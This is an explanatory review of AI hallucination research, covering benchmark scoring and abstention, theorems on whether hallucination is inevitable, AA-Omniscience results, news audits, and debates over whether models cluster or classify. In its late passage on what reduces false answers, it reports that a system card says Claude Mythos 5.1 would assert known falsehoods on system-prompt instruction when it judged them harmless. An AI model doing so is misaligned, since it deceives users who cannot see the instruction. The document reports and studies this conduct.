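Post-training should teach a model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this *abstention*. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

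Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The guesser will rank above the more honest model on a test that scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

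Some school exams discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests for models do the same and state the rule in their instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention earns none. If c is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

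c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't follow from its formula. The table compares the expected score for answering with and without the penalty.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
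| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

With the penalty, a model should abstain when it is 60% sure and answer when it is 90% sure. Stating the threshold matters because the right choice depends on it. At a threshold of 0.5, where a mistake loses only one point, a model that is 60% sure should answer. Testers could also vary the threshold to check whether a model abstains at the right times.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much hallucination the tests cause or how much a new scoring rule would prevent. Test scores may also not be the only incentive to guess. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred a falsehood, stated confidently or just without a hedge, to an admission of ignorance. A developer who trains a model on such preferences would reward guessing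 even if every test penalised it.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Their result covers only models that remain calibrated to their source text, and post-training can make them less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Poor calibration does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that becomes more confident in its false statements is also badly calibrated.

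Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of correct answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The example refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, although this one would be limited as an explainer.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a world in which each question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer program could in principle produce. A model hallucinates if it gets any of those answers wrong. They list all the models of a certain class alongside all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong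 at least once, whatever its design or training. A refinement of the argument makes every model on the list wrong on infinitely many questions.

One weakness of this argument is that the correct answers in it are chosen specifically to make the models fail. It shows that no model can learn every conceivable set of answers, but not that a model can't learn the actual facts about the sky or diabetes.

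Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare. A model that fails on every question longer than a million words makes infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone would ever see one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that suitable training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data. They conclude that frequent hallucinations are due to the data or the algorithm, not to the kind of limit Xu and colleagues describe. But the result requires enough data, and the necessary text may not exist for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

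Imamura points out that a system can also avoid all false answers by never answering, so what matters is how many questions it can safely answer. The limits he proves concern formal domains such as mathematics. For example, some systems of axioms are so expressive that no program can correctly sort all of their provable statements from all of their refutable ones, though a program can do this for simpler systems, such as arithmetic with only addition. Imamura notes that these theorems give no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

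Two more results concern a trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and covering everything true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, consider a program that sees one valid example after another from an unknown "language", which can be any infinite set of strings. The program knows only a list of candidate languages and gets no feedback on its output. They prove that it can still reach a point after which it produces only new, valid examples.

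Avoiding errors may narrow the program's range of output. Suppose the candidate languages are the whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the program has seen 4, 8 and 20. If it continues with multiples of four, it will be right whichever language is the true one. But if the true language is the even numbers, it will never produce 6 or 10.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot eventually produce every valid statement without also producing invalid ones. This limit disappears if the model also receives examples of invalid statements, which is roughly what it gets when people correct its answers during post-training. Explaining something also doesn't require producing every true statement about it, since a child who asks why the sky is blue needs only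 one good answer.

Even if base models must err, it doesn't follow that hallucination is inevitable, because a finished chatbot can decline to answer and need not reproduce the statistics of its training text. This doesn't mean that anyone has built a broadly useful chatbot that never hallucinates.

Telling a model when to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of 50 items, some answerable and others calling for abstention. With instructions on when to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered a question they should have declined, but they declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Developers can instead train models to abstain. According to *I-CALM* (2026), existing methods include giving the model an explicit abstention option and adjusting its rewards to account for abstention.

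### What the theorems imply for explanations

An explanation usually combines a widely known mechanism with much rarer details. Many texts say that dulaglutide helps the body release insulin after a meal, but only one may name a particular hospital that took part in the trial. A model can therefore describe the mechanism correctly and then invent the hospital's name in the same confident tone. The theory predicts errors mainly in the name, so a correct mechanism gives a reader little reason to trust it.

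Models also invent citations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Kalai and Vempala argue that there is no statistical reason a model must invent citations. Although nobody can work out a paper's title from its subject, most publications appear several times, in other papers, catalogues and researchers' CVs. They say the same of systematic facts such as sums, which a model can work out from rules. One possible reason models still invent citations is that they have limited capacity and have to store much else besides titles.

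The theorems assume error-free training text, but real text often repeats false explanations, such as the idea that the sky gets its colour from the sea. Explanations of rare subjects are also riskier, because even the basic mechanism of a rare disease may appear in only a few texts.

Longer explanations also tend to be riskier, because each added detail could be wrong. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If an explanation includes ten rare details, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A simpler explanation for a child may well be safer in this respect, since it can usually leave out the hospital, the date and the citation.

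When a detail is worth including, a model can state it less precisely instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is much more likely to be true, and for many explanations it is all the reader needs.

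## How often current models make things up

Kalai and colleagues want tests to take points away for wrong answers, and one prominent test, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, already does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as having 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One question asks which type of error the programming language JavaScript gives when a program uses the delete operator on "super.prop". Another asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

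An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions were meant to be ones only an expert in the field could answer. Models have to answer from memory, without a search tool. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Another model then grades each response. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the percentages of questions that a model answers correctly, partly correctly, incorrectly and not at all, the main scores are:

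- **Accuracy** = c
- **Hallucination rate** = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- **Index** = c − i

The *hallucination rate* is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Partly correct answers count as neither right nor wrong. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

A wrong answer therefore costs one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

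### A year of results

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but when GPT-5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining.

Scores on the same version of the test then rose quickly. In Artificial Analysis' ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached an index of 33, Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44.

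In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed 600 questions that it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some of the rest and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the new questions are unlikely to explain the rise in the index from 4.8 to 67.

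Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and index of 67 imply that it answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions incorrectly. On the remaining 9% it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere between 51% and 63%.

The table shows what several models did per 100 questions. Most of the numbers of wrong answers come from the same kind of calculation.

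| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

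Small differences in these rates mean little. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Fable 5's hallucination rate as 55% when the model came out, but in September it was 63.6% according to Artificial Analysis, which had upgraded its grading models in August. That upgrade may account for some of the difference. Fable 5's results also depend partly on another version of Claude, because Anthropic's safety system passes it some questions, mostly scientific ones.

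### Why the most accurate model can have a high rate

Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model that Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested by September, but it had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5. It attempted 93.4% of the questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about two more right answers than Fable 5 and about two more wrong ones, so the two models had the same index score.

The hallucination rate leaves out every question a model gets right. As a model learns more, the rate can rise without the model making more mistakes, because fewer questions are counted. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 gave 24, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 73%.

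Someone who has just received an answer cares more about the chance that it is wrong. Among the answers graded as simply right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 26% of Fable 5.1's. The figure for Fable 5.2, on the newer questions, is about 13%. Haiku's hallucination rate was low because it often abstained when it could not answer correctly, so the low rate does not show that its answers were reliable.

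A model can have a rate of 57% even if its confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 87% confident in each of its answers to 91 questions and can't answer the other nine. It will get about 79 right and 12 wrong, and abstain on nine, just like Fable 5.2. Because it is equally confident in all 91 answers, it could avoid the 12 errors only by giving up the 79 correct answers. Its best option would be to answer and mention its doubt. AA-Omniscience doesn't record how confident models are, so the results can't show whether Fable 5.2 resembles this model or is certain of things that are false.

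At the other extreme, a model can have a very low rate because it hardly answers anything. MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at one point had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%. On version 1.1, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

The two lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, both 4%, belong to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, each must have given at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. But the three highest indexes, all 64 or above, belong to settings of Fable 5.2. The Gemini models therefore scored no higher than 64, which at a 4% hallucination rate means they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. A patient asking about a drug dose might sensibly prefer a model that answers "I don't know" more often, while someone who intends to check every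 answer might prefer the one that answers more questions correctly.

### Checking longer answers

These results do not mean that 12% of the sentences in one of Fable 5.2's explanations are false. The questions are deliberately hard, while an explanation of why the sky is blue needs only facts that appear in thousands of texts. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the comparison between models may not hold for easier or harder questions. A model writing an explanation can also leave out a detail it is unsure of, but it needs that detail to answer a test question.

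Short questions also don't test for some of the ways an explanation can fail. A model could correctly answer every factual question about the dulaglutide trial and still write that the drug is "safe and effective for young people", or leave out the BMI result a parent needs.

Researchers have developed tests that check long answers claim by claim. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues split biographies written by models into short claims and calculated the percentage that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for the ChatGPT of that time. This score measures only precision, so a model can score well by saying very little.

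Wei, Yang and colleagues addressed this problem in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They had a model split each answer into claims and check them with Google searches. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported claims, and K the number of supported facts a reader would want, then:

- **Precision** P = S ÷ (S + N)
- **Recall** R = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
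- **Score** = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a reader wants 20 facts about type 2 diabetes. An answer with 16 supported claims and four unsupported ones has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. An answer with four supported claims and no unsupported ones has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so it scores only 0.33. The formula therefore ranks the longer answer higher, although a frightened patient might prefer the one without unsupported claims.

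The automatic check agreed with human annotators on 72% of the claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with the automatic check in 76. The check is therefore useful for comparing models but not reliable enough to settle whether a particular claim is true.

Checking claims separately can also miss the most important part of an explanation. If a checker splits "The sky is blue because the sea is blue" at "because", it may approve both halves, which are true, and miss the false claim that one causes the other.

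Some newer tests grade the work as a whole. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, models carry out 120 legal tasks and produce the documents a lawyer would. Three judge models compare this work with the source documents, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. This is closer to what a reader needs, since one invented clause can ruin otherwise sound advice. But the test mainly catches conflicts with the supplied documents, not errors in what a model recalls from training.

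### Questions with a false premise

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so a model that doesn't know it should abstain. If a question has a false premise, a model should instead say that the premise is false.

In April 2025, people discovered that typing an invented saying into Google, followed by the word "meaning", often produced an explanation. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers shown above the search results, gave its meaning as "you can't trick the same person twice".

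This is a rather good guess at what such a phrase might mean. The hallucination was treating the phrase as an established saying. A better answer would have been "I can't find this saying, but it might mean that you can't fool the same person twice." Google responded that its systems try to find the most relevant results even when a search is nonsensical and the web has little information about it.

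The badger example can't show how often AI Overviews did this, because it is an anecdote and people naturally shared the funniest failures. But false premises also caused problems under controlled conditions, in Le Jeune and colleagues' test of brief answers.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has separate sections on factual hallucinations and false premises. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. This shows improvement over earlier Claude models, but not how often Mythos Preview still accepts a false premise.

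### An audit of answers about the news

Tests of a model on its own leave out the search tools and instructions that come with a finished product. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest audit of such products, examined answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

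The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This figure covers several kinds of fault, though headlines often presented it as the share of answers that were wrong. According to EBU (2025), 31% of the answers had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information. So in at least 25% of the answers, the significant problem was something other than accuracy.

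Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. If an answer credits a true report to the wrong broadcaster, the reader still gets the news right but is directed to the wrong place to check it. Wrong attributions matter most when the answer is false.

A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists the kinds of error in more detail. They include links to sources that do not exist, false claims about whether a source is available, an over-confident tone, and answers that change too easily with the wording of a question. The list also includes refusals to answer legitimate questions about the news, although AA-Omniscience would score a refusal above a wrong answer.

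The audit followed a smaller BBC study from February 2025 and found some improvement since. The audit's 20% isn't directly comparable to a score on AA-Omniscience, because the assistants could search the web and the questions were about recent events, which a model can't have learned in training. News is also a hard case for an explainer, because a correct answer may be out of date a day later.

The study's graders were professionals who knew the subject, but they worked for organisations with a stake in the result, as the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services. The study is good evidence that access to sources did not make the assistants of 2025 reliable. It does not give an error rate for those of late 2026, because the products have changed a great deal since then.

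### What reduces false answers

Retrieval helps by giving the model a text to work from. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that search a database of legal documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the database. Some of the companies had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, or nearly so.

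The models in that study are old, but a current model could fail for the same reasons. The search may find the wrong document, or the model may misread the right one. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in computing usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead will find pages about something else, and may explain the wrong thing and cite real sources for it.

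A citation therefore helps only if a person or program checks that the source exists, contains the claim, and is about the same thing. Checking that the source exists is easy to automate. The other two checks require reading it, which the person asking often hoped to avoid.

Training a model to abstain can have a larger effect. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. By AA-Omniscience's formula, the hallucination rate fell from 99% to 33%. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training to abstain.

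Something similar happened between two versions of Gemini. On the original AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, which implies about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33, which implies about 22. The newer model answered about as many questions correctly but gave little more than half as many wrong answers, which shows that a developer can reduce hallucination a lot without adding to a model's factual knowledge.

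Users probably can't achieve as much with a prompt. AA-Omniscience already tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, and even so they produced the high rates in the table. Asking a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know is still worthwhile, but it won't prevent every false answer.

New models do not always abstain more. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Artificial Analysis found nearly the same pattern in Fable 5.1. The two separate tests suggest that Anthropic's update made its models more likely to answer but not much better at abstaining when they would be wrong.

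According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Neither retrieval nor better knowledge would fix this. Readers usually can't see the system prompt, so they can't tell that the product's developer asked for the false statement.

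## The argument that a statistical model clusters but does not classify

More knowledge and more frequent abstention would reduce hallucination, but they would not address the sceptic's premise about clustering, which also applies to correct answers. If a model groups things only by resemblance, it may be right about familiar cases and still go wrong wherever appearances mislead, as with whales, which look like fish but are mammals.

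### Four animals

Suppose someone describes four animals by whether they live in water, fly and nurse their young, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Animal | Lives in water | Flies | Nurses its young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Clustering groups items by resemblance alone. A simple clustering program might count the features on which two animals differ. If the only features are whether an animal lives in water and whether it flies, the whale differs from the bat on both and from the shark on neither, so the program groups the whale with the shark and the bat with the sparrow.

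Classification applies a standard. If the standard is "nurses its young", the whale belongs with the bat, and putting it with the shark is a mistake. When the clustering program groups the whale with the shark, that isn't a mistake, because nobody gave the program a standard to apply, and the grouping would even be useful for deciding which animals need a tank.

Grouping whales with sharks because they look alike would not help a child who asks why whales come to the surface. Whales surface because they have lungs and breathe air, like other mammals. Someone who reasoned from their resemblance to sharks would expect them to have gills.

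Adding features can make the two sortings match. Mammals have three small bones in each middle ear and a single bone on each side of the lower jaw, while sharks and sparrows have neither. The table shows how the program sorts the animals as it uses more features.

| Features counted | Differences between whale and shark | Differences between whale and bat | Closer to the whale |
|---|---|---|---|
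| Water, flight | 0 | 2 | Shark |
| The same, plus nursing | 1 | 2 | Shark |
| The same, plus ear bones | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| The same, plus jaw bones | 3 | 2 | Bat |

With all five features, the program sorts the animals into exactly the same groups as the nursing standard. It would also produce those groups with only three features if a difference in nursing counted three times as much as a difference in any other feature.

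Resemblance depends on which features count and how much. *To Cognize is to Categorize* (Harnad, 2005) illustrates this with Satosi Watanabe's "Ugly Duckling theorem". Two ducklings are yellow and a young swan isn't. But if the swan sits between them, the swan and the first duckling share the feature of being to the left of the second duckling. If every possible feature had equal weight, the swan would resemble each duckling as much as the ducklings resemble each other.

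There can also be several correct ways to sort the same items. A farmer may want to sort chicks by sex on one day and by species on another. Harnad argues that a program can't work out from the chicks alone which sorting is right, and that it needs feedback about its errors.

### The argument in full

The sceptic's case has four premises:

1. *Training:* Language models learn from unlabelled text by statistical fit.
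2. *Resemblance:* Learning of this kind produces only groupings by resemblance.
3. *Concepts:* A concept needs a standard that says what belongs under it and why.
4. *Explanation:* Explaining something requires concepts.

If all four premises are true, language models can't explain anything, although they can write text that looks like an explanation. The premises draw on several writers, who don't all accept this conclusion.

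*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) describes chatbots as programs that search huge amounts of data for patterns and generate statistically probable outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) rejects the view that models merely match such patterns and grasp none of the concepts behind them. The link between unsupervised learning and clustering comes from Harnad, who was writing about sensory input long before ChatGPT existed.

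Most of the premise about concepts also comes from Harnad, who holds that learning to categorise requires the possibility of error and that every category has features that make things members of it. The premise about explanation is harder to attribute. Beckmann and Queloz quote the view that concepts are "the fundamental units of understanding", while Chomsky and colleagues make the more specific demand that an explanation give causes.

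### Labels and feedback in training

Much of the text that models learn from states what things are. "A whale is a mammal" contains the same information as a label, though it isn't one in the technical sense that came up in the dispute over Benzon's trial.

Pretraining also involves a kind of correction. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next and computes a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave that token. If the text reads "A whale is a mammal", the penalty is 0.11 if the model gave "mammal" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce such penalties, whereas the program that clustered the four animals had no correct answer to learn from.

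However, this standard rewards agreement with the text even when the text is wrong. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists that a whale is a fish, and a model training on that chapter would be penalized less for predicting "fish". Any model of text can also be used to classify statements, as in Kalai and colleagues' "Is It Valid?" test, but it may classify them badly.

Post-training adds feedback about whether an answer is good. This resembles the trial and error that Harnad considers necessary, although raters judge the model's sentences about whales, not its interactions with whales. The premise about training therefore fairly describes most of the data a model learns from, but not how developers make a finished chatbot.

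### What prediction can produce

Even if models learned only by predicting text, concluding that they learn only resemblances would repeat the redescription fallacy. Beckmann and Queloz make much the same objection and support it with evidence.

Their first example is *grokking*, in which a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to do well on examples it has never seen. The change usually comes with a drop in the model's internal complexity, as if a short rule had replaced a long list. This change is hard to explain if the model only compares new examples with stored ones.

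Their best-known example comes from research on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Researchers found a *feature*, a direction in the model's internal numbers, that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. The feature reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

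This experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes, and that a model can connect inputs with little surface resemblance, such as a photograph and a phrase in another language. But recognising a bridge under many descriptions doesn't require knowing what makes something a bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish between understanding a concept, knowing facts, and grasping a principle that connects the facts. For example, a model might have a feature for whales, store the fact that they breathe air, and have a general mechanism that links being a mammal with having lungs. Only the mechanism would help with a mammal that the training text hardly mentions.

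They also accept that models rely partly on memorised text and crude rules of thumb. A model may use a general mechanism for one question and a superficial cue for another, so a reader can't assume that whatever produced a good explanation of whales will also work for bats.

### How well models' clusters match human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the embeddings of language models contain human categories. It used data from three classic psychological studies, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in which people judged members of categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

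The researchers took the embeddings of these items from more than 40 models and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. K-means places each item in the cluster whose centre is nearest.

They measured agreement with the human categories by *adjusted mutual information*, which is 1 when two sortings are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance. For the four animals, clustering by water and flight scores −0.5 against the nursing standard, which is worse than chance, and clustering by all five features scores 1.

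All the models did significantly better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings that enter the network and about 0.55 for the best layer inside it. BERT-large, an old model with only 340 million parameters (adjustable weights), scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec and GloVe, two simple programs for making word embeddings, scored about as well as many modern models. Basic statistics about which words occur together are evidently enough to reproduce much of the human sorting.

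The models were much less good at matching *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this ranking with people's ratings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, most models scored below 0.2, and BERT reached 0.38. The layers that produced the best clusters did even worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

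Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss finer distinctions of meaning, such as how typical a member is of its category. This could matter to an explainer, because a child who asks what a bird is will learn more from a robin than from a penguin. But it isn't evidence that models lack standards. A penguin is fully a bird, though an atypical one, so someone who applied a strict standard and ignored resemblance would also do poorly at matching people's judgments of typicality.

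The researchers also report that the models' clusters were more efficient than human categories, on a score that is better for simple groupings whose members lie close together. Part of this advantage probably comes from using k-means to form the clusters, since the method is designed to keep their members close together. The efficiency score had no significant relationship with the models' performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

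The study covers only open models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. It leaves out models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their developers don't release the embeddings. It also measures embeddings rather than answers, and a model whose embeddings put "penguin" closer to "bird" than "robin" is might still answer correctly that a robin is the more typical bird. K-means will find clusters in any set of numbers, so the results don't show that the models work by clustering.

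### How models represent hierarchies

Clusters alone don't express the fact that every mammal is an animal but not every animal is a mammal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) looked for such relations in the open model families Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet.

They represent a feature such as "is an animal" by a vector, a list of numbers that has both a direction and a length. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a shape with one corner for each. According to their theory, a more specific concept adds something at right angles to the more general one:

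animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, which gives zero when the vectors are at right angles. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1) and "bird" is (1, −1). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1), and (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. Moving from "mammal" to "bird" changes only the second number, so the result is just as much an animal as before. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but Park and colleagues report that the concepts they tested fit the theory.

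*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles and shapes arise trivially in spaces with many dimensions and appear even where they shouldn't. Vectors in Gemma 2B have 2,048 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of only about 1/√2048, or 0.02, where 0 means a right angle. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy.

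Other evidence from the researchers is harder to attribute to chance. In slides about the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) report that the angles between concepts reflect how closely WordNet relates them, and they use shuffled vectors for comparison.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute the hierarchy to how often words occur near each other. They found that words do so more often the closer they are in WordNet. By the formula they fitted, words one step apart, such as "bird" and "animal", appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. The figure is about 1.2 for words two steps apart, such as "bird" and "fish", and barely above 1 for words four steps apart, such as "bird" and "flower".

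They then proved that, under mild conditions, such a pattern makes embeddings divide in a particular order. In their example, the first direction reflects only how general a word is. The next separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B.

Their result counts partly against the sceptic, because a hierarchy of kinds can emerge from counting which words occur together, so learning from text gives more than clusters of similar things. But it also supports the sceptic, because word2vec has the hierarchy too, and nobody would call word2vec an explainer. Finding the hierarchy in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model has any standard for what a mammal is.

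### Categories with blurred edges

People might also fail a test for having concepts if it required an exact standard of membership. Rosch found that people rate an orange as a much better example of a fruit than a squash. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that membership itself can be a matter of degree. People may be unsure whether a sticking plaster counts as clothing, for example, so by that test hardly anyone would have a concept of clothing.

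The sceptic can accept that concepts have blurred edges, because anyone who calls a trombone clothing is still wrong. For something to be a concept, some uses of it must be mistakes. Harnad contrasts categorising with the way sand responds to the wind, since sand moves differently when the wind changes direction but can't move incorrectly.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss two ways a language model might meet this weaker requirement. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge a use of the concept right or wrong, as they plainly can when a model calls a whale a fish. Others think an internal state must have the function of representing something, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Natural selection gave hearts their function, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training similarly gives functions to a model's internal states. If they are right,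 a model that says it is the Golden Gate Bridge has misapplied a concept.

The sceptic also requires a standard for why something belongs, but people can classify well without being able to state one. Harnad's example is sorting newborn chicks by sex. The best experts need years of practice under masters, and they reputedly can't put into words the features they rely on. But Irving Biederman identified the features by analysing the chicks' abdomens with a computer, and taught them to novices as explicit rules. The novices soon reached a level that otherwise takes months of training, though they didn't match the top experts.

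The chick sexers had a standard they couldn't explain, whereas a language model may repeat a textbook definition of "mammal" without being able to apply it.

### Words and the things they name

Harnad thinks a model lacks *grounding*, a connection between words and the things they refer to, which is more basic than a standard. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words. At least some words need grounding. According to Harnad, people first ground words by dealing with things, as when they learn which mushrooms to eat.

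*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A person who has grounded those words through experience can learn the rest from definitions. Harnad argues that ChatGPT has not grounded even one word, so definitions can't ground any others for it.

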